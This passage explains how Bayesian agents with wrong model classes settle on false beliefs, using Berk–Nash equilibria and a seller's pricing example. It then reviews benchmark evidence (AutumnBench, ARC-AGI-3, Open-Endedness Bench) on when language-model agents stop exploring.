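which is highest at q = 0.5. That model costs exactly one bit per symbol, while q = 0.6 costs 1.029 bits. The difference is small, but after 1,000 symbols it has multiplied the odds in favour of 0.5 over 0.6 by more than 700 million.

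If the agent starts with a uniform prior, then after about 16,600 symbols it is 99% sure that q is within 0.01 of 0.5. Its estimate is steady and its uncertainty is close to zero, so it passes almost any internal test. Yet it still gives the next symbol a probability of one half, which means a log loss of one bit, the same as a random guess. A model in which each symbol differs from the one before would have zero loss after the first symbol.

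If two models are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two models, one with a 25% chance of heads and one with a 75% chance. Each head triples the odds of the 75% model, and each tail triples the odds of the 25% model. The agent is more than 99% sure of one model once the numbers of heads and tails differ by five, which takes 25 tosses on average. If it kept tossing forever, it would switch between being this sure of one model and this sure of the other infinitely often.

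### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In Berk's theorem, the agent has no influence on the data. In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended the theorem to agents whose actions affect the data. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the action that is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs give positive probability only to the models in its class that are closest to the truth. Closeness depends on the data that the action generates. Under certain conditions, if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

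Suppose a customer buys at price p with probability 1 − 0.5p, so the best price is 1 and earns 0.50 per customer on average. The seller underestimates how much customers care about price. Every model it considers puts the probability of buying at a − 0.25p, where only a is unknown, and the best price under such a model is 2a. The seller keeps each price until the share of customers who buy is clear, fits a to that share, and then sets the price to 2a.

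| Price | Share of customers who buy | Best-fitting a | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 25% | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 37.5% | 0.688 | 1.38 |
| 1.38 | 31.3% | 0.656 | 1.31 |
| 1.33 (the limit) | 33.3% | 0.667 | 1.33 |

The price approaches 1.33, where the seller earns only 0.44 per customer. The model correctly predicts that a third of customers will buy at that price, so this outcome is also a self-confirming equilibrium. But here no model in the seller's class is true, so trying more varied prices could not lead the seller to a true one.

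In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's predictions can be wrong even about what it observes. Suppose the seller gives a randomly chosen half of the customers a discount of 0.40, and the prices settle at about 1.53 and 1.13. The model predicts that 28% of customers will buy at the higher price and 38% at the lower one, but the true figures are 23% and 43%. No single value of a can fit both, so the seller keeps the value that fits best overall and remains in equilibrium, even though it can see that its predictions are wrong.

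### Checks that can reveal a wrong class

Concentration shows only that one model fits the data better than the others in the class. An agent can test the class itself with a predictive check, which compares a feature of the real data with the same feature in data the model generates.

The result depends on which feature the agent checks. In the first 20 symbols of the alternating sequence, half are ones, as the coin model predicts. But the symbol also changes at all 19 opportunities, which a fair coin would do in one of every 524,288 sequences on average. An agent that checked only the share of ones would never notice a problem. Likewise, the seller who offers discounts could miss the error by checking total sales but find it by checking sales at each price.

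Comparing the coin class with a rival model avoids the need to choose a feature. One rival class assumes a fixed but unknown probability that each symbol differs from the last, with a uniform prior over that probability. Averaged over its prior, this class gives the first 20 symbols a probability of 1 in 40. The coin class, averaged in the same way, gives them a probability of 1 in 3.9 million, so the data are about 97,000 times as probable under the rival class.

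The agent still needs a way to find the rival model, since Bayes' rule only moves probability among models the agent already considers. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) discusses this "problem of new theory". It traces one approach to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who suggested that an agent start with a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses and expand it when someone puts forward a new one.

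### Wrong models that survive a better rival

In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, the economist Cuimin Ba studies agents that switch to a competing model when it explains their data sufficiently better than their current one. The agent computes the probability of all its data under each model, divides the competing model's result by the current model's, and switches if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is above 1, so a slight advantage isn't enough.

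This rule removes some of the errors that a Berk–Nash equilibrium allows. If the seller who offers discounts compares the fitted model with the true demand curve, the evidence for the true curve grows slightly with each customer. With a threshold of 100, the seller switches after about 800 customers on average.

The seller who charges everyone 1.33 may never switch models. At that price, both models predict that a third of customers will buy, so new sales don't favor either one. Ba finds that a wrong model can persist against every competitor, including the correct one, even with infinitely many observations. Whether it persists depends on how accurately it predicts what the agent sees in equilibrium and how tightly its prior is concentrated around the parameter values that make those predictions.

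The prior matters because a model that spreads its probability over many possibilities assigns less probability to the data than one that starts with the right answer. Suppose the seller always charges 1.33 and starts with 20 equally likely values of a, only one of which predicts sales at that price correctly. The rival model puts all its probability on the true demand curve. By the time the data have ruled out the other 19 values, the rival has assigned 20 times as much probability to the observed sales as the seller's model has. A seller with a threshold of 10 switches to the rival, and one with a threshold of 100 probably doesn't. If the seller had been certain of the right value of a from the start, the ratio of the two probabilities would have stayed at 1.

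A correct model can lose support in the same way if its prior is spread over many possibilities. Ba shows that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can therefore be more robust than a correct one. In an application to people who choose how hard to work, overconfidence in one's ability is more robust than underconfidence.

A better fit also doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Which Misperceptions Persist?*, Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani study populations in which models spread if they lead to higher payoffs. A wrong model can persist in such a population because an alternative that fits the existing data better leads its users to choose a worse action.

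The seller at 1.33 could expose the error by charging 1 for a while. The fitted model predicts that 42% of customers will buy at that price, but 50% will. After about 330 customers, on average, the new sales would be 100 times as likely under the true demand curve as under the fitted model. The test would bring in about 18 more than charging the usual price, but the seller's model predicts a loss of about 9, so the seller has no reason to run it.

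## Language-model agents that decide when they have explored enough

OLAM, L* and RF-UCRL follow explicit stopping rules, so researchers can prove what each rule guarantees. A language-model agent often has no such rule and is told to explore until it judges that it understands the environment. Those proofs don't cover this judgement, so the evidence comes from experiments in which agents stop when they choose and then take a test.

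### A test that begins when the agent chooses

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a protocol in which the agent decides when it has explored enough. The agent first explores an environment without any reward or time limit, and can reset it as often as it likes. It ends exploration by selecting an action called "go-to-test", and then gets a task in a modified version of the environment. It knows from the start what kind of task to expect, but not the details.

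AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble arcade or board games, and others imitate things like plant growth. The agent can press four arrow keys, click on a cell, wait or reset. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- Masked-frame prediction: the agent watches a recording with part of the later frames hidden, and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
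- Change detection: one rule of the world changes partway through, and the agent has to identify the step at which this happens.
- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets.

These tasks can put the agent in situations that it never produced while exploring, so on-policy accuracy isn't enough to pass them.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025. Each model attempted each problem once. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results. The table also shows the share of a world's rules that took effect at least once while the agent explored.

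| | Overall score | Rules triggered before stopping | Worlds explored without any reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | 92.5% | 0 of 43 |
| o3 | 27.5% | 78.4% | 3 of 43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 82.5% | 31 of 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 70.1% | 4 of 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 74.2% | 7 of 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 69.3% | 8 of 43 |

Humans scored higher than the models in every world and on every type of task. On masked frames, where a random guess is right 17% of the time, the models scored between 19.5% and 30.2%.

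The percentile raises the human score above a typical participant's. On a task with a right or wrong result, the baseline counts a problem as solved if at least five of the 20 people solved it. If every person had a 36% chance of solving each such problem, the human score would be about 90%. Warrier and colleagues chose the percentile because paid online participants differ a lot in effort. It is a reasonable estimate of what an attentive person can do, but it doesn't show how far ahead of the models the average participant was.

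A low score also doesn't prove that the agent's model was wrong, because to do well an agent needs both an accurate model and the ability to use it. Warrier and colleagues gave a simple program the true rules of each world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks.

### What the agents had not tried when they stopped

The rule counts are the most direct evidence that the models stopped too early. When a model chose to take the test, it had not yet seen an average of 18% to 31% of the rules in action, depending on the model. Each model also tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.40, and four of the five were statistically significant.

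Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 16% of the variation in a model's scores. Triggering a rule once is a much weaker condition than coverage. An agent that sees the lamp flash once has triggered the flashing rule, but it may not know whether the flash depended on the last press or the last ten.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one world show how an agent can explore and still keep a false model. The world starts with a single blue cell that moves by itself. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left, and noted that the controls were reversed. After more presses, it concluded that the left arrow moves the cell right and the other three arrows move it left. At the left edge, the cell then moved back and forth in the same way whichever arrow Claude pressed, which should have cast doubt on this rule.

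The notes include no use of the wait action during exploration. Claude used "step" to check whether the world changed by itself, but that action is meant for moving through a recording frame by frame. It noted that nothing moved automatically. A few waits would very likely have shown the cell moving on its own. Claude went to the test instead, where the recording showed the cell moving while the player did nothing.

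This fits a broader difference in what people and models tried. Warrier and colleagues counted each distinct action only once and found that people devoted about 12.5% of these actions to resets and the same share to waiting, while every model devoted less than 7% to both together. The comparison for waiting isn't quite fair, because the display people used advanced three to eight times per second and recorded a wait whenever the person did nothing, whereas the models had to choose to wait.

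After a reset, people also repeated more of what they had just done than the models did, as an experimenter would to isolate the effect of one change. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and just after each reset by finding the longest series of actions that occurred in the same order in both. This series averaged 64% of the compared window for people and between 19% and 36% for the models.

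### How long each kind of agent explored

The paper's appendix says human and model interactions differ in length by an order of magnitude, but gives no step counts. People probably explored for longer. At three to eight frames per second, they could take 180 to 480 steps in one minute. Claude 4 Sonnet's full record of a problem, including the test, averaged 13,271 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text). Most of the grids have 256 cells, so even at one token per cell, that record could hold only about 52 grids.

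The models usually had room to continue when they stopped. The average record filled 1.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's context window and 23% of o3's. But more exploration of the same kind might not have helped much. After Warrier and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the length of o3's interactions was unrelated to its scores, and the correlation for Qwen was weak (0.20).

Warrier and colleagues also measured how concentrated an agent's actions became, on a scale where 1 means it used all its actions equally often. People reached lower values sooner, which the researchers take as a sign of more effective learning. But this measure alone can't distinguish an agent that has learned from one that is stuck, since either would score 0.06 if it chose one of four actions 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

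### Which explanations have been tested

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models design experiments and update their beliefs. They measured the differences in resets, waiting and rules triggered, but they call the idea that people use resets to test hypotheses a conjecture. They acknowledge that showing a causal link would require an intervention, such as making a model reset more often and checking whether its score rises.

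The claim about beliefs rests on the models' written reasoning. The models often recognised that the test recording contradicted a rule they had learned, but relied on the rule anyway. Warrier and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happened.

They tested whether their instructions caused the low scores. On eight of the worlds, they gave three of the models three alternative sets of instructions, including one with worked examples. The best set differed from model to model, and no model scored above 27% with any of them.

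The models' limited memory may be another cause. At every step, they received the full record of their actions and observations, along with any notes they had chosen to keep, but not their earlier reasoning. Unless a model had written down why it tried something, it had to work out the reason again. Later results on a different test suggest that losing earlier reasoning can matter a great deal.

### Scores of current models

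Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model with a score in the paper, reached 39.9% on AutumnBench. It scored 55.8% on planning and 44.2% on masked frames, but only 19.8% on change detection. In 12 of the worlds, no model solved any task. Opus 4.6 is well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The best evidence about those models comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that *Tycho* writes its programs for, in which the games come without instructions.

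Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, tested a program that learned nothing and simply kept track of which states it had explored. It beat the language-model agents of the time on a preview of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% (Rodionov, 2026, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the full benchmark, attributed the performance gap between people and models partly to weak exploration and a failure to revise hypotheses.

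By September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had reported near-perfect results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
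| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest in the first of these conditions, at 81.2%. In the second, the software around the model preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for the earlier GPT-5.6. Much of what looked like poor exploration on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore forgetting. The same may be true of AutumnBench, where the models also lost their earlier reasoning, but the AutumnBench paper has no comparison that would show this.

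GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. That figure is less settled than the two main scores because Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the foundation revised five metrics after publication.

Unlike AutumnBench, where the agent can explore without penalty and has to decide when its model is finished, ARC-AGI-3 counts every action towards the score and lets the agent stop exploring as soon as it knows enough to complete the level. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that the agent's model was good enough for the routes it took, but the model may still be wrong about objects the agent never touched. Success across a wide enough range of goals would require an accurate model of the whole environment, but a game with a handful of levels sets only a few goals.

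### Programs that reproduce every recorded transition

Some agents on ARC-AGI-3 write the rules of a game as a program, and use an explicit internal criterion to decide whether to trust it. The agent accepts the program once it reproduces everything that has happened so far. In Rodionov's system, the check has three steps:

1. The program reconstructs the starting state of each recorded attempt and draws it. All 4,096 cells of the picture must match the record.
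2. The program applies the recorded actions one at a time.
3. After each action, its picture and the status of the game must match the record again.

If anything differs, the agent revises the program and repeats the check. This costs no actions in the real game.

Passing the check shows that the program is in the version space, but not how many other programs are too. A program that stored the recorded pictures and played them back would also pass. Rodionov therefore keeps asking the agent to replace special cases with general rules, because simpler programs are more likely to hold in new situations. But the simplest program can still be wrong. For example, after any series of presses without a flash, the simplest program for the lamp machine is "it never flashes".

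Rodionov's first agent also has a tool that tests the program during play. The tool predicts the result of each planned action, carries out the action in the game, and abandons the plan at the first wrong prediction. This can expose errors along the planned route, but not elsewhere. With GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

A follow-up study, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), compares four versions of a simpler agent. The first only has to describe the rules in words, although it can still run code. The second adds a program, the third adds requests to simplify it, and the fourth adds the replay check. The table gives their average scores on the public games, at two levels of reasoning effort for each model.

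| Model and effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with the replay check scored highest in every row, but its lead over the simplified program ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points. Each agent played each game only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The version with the check also came with ready-made templates and tools, so the check may not explain the whole advantage. This version used roughly two to three times as many resources as the one that used only words.

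With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the checked version scored 98.8 and the version that used only words scored 96.0. Both completed every level. That model came out after the games were public, and its training data may have included them, so Rodionov treats these scores as evidence about the public games only.

The checked version sometimes failed badly. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, it scored 4.8 on one game, compared with between 47 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. In a run that Rodionov excluded for technical reasons, the agent took 1,008 actions on a level for which the human baseline is 61. Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. When a later version of the agent has failed a level after many actions, it gets an extra prompt to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. That version averaged 82.0, up from 74.8, but Rodionov had also made the game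 software faster.

An agent can complete a level without understanding the game. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones. Rodionov's own scores measure how well the agents played, not how accurate their accepted programs were in states the agents had never visited.

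### Research agents that stop with time left

Agents that do open-ended research also have to decide when further experiments are pointless. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 119 runs in which agents improved chip designs, trained language models or tried to beat a training-speed record. These agents were looking for better results, not a complete model of an environment, but the records show when they stopped investigating.

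In the chip-design tasks, no agent used all its time, and the median run stopped after 19% of it. On all five tasks, the best run stopped later than the worst. If stopping time were unrelated to quality, this would happen only one time in 32. This pattern doesn't prove that stopping later produced better designs, because an agent that is making progress has more reason to continue.

Across 85 runs, the number of steps an agent took had almost no correlation with the outcome (0.03), but the number of new ideas it first tested in the second half of the run had a correlation of 0.53. In chip design, an agent's fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real improvement. An agent that keeps refining one idea may therefore see its progress slow and conclude that no further improvement is possible, even though untried ideas could still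 help.

The agents were also poor judges of their own progress. In the chip-design tasks, when an agent judged a result to be an improvement, the design beat the agent's previous best 29% of the time, compared with 31% when it gave no verdict. In these tasks, an agent that stopped when its results no longer seemed to be improving would be relying on a signal that carried almost no information.
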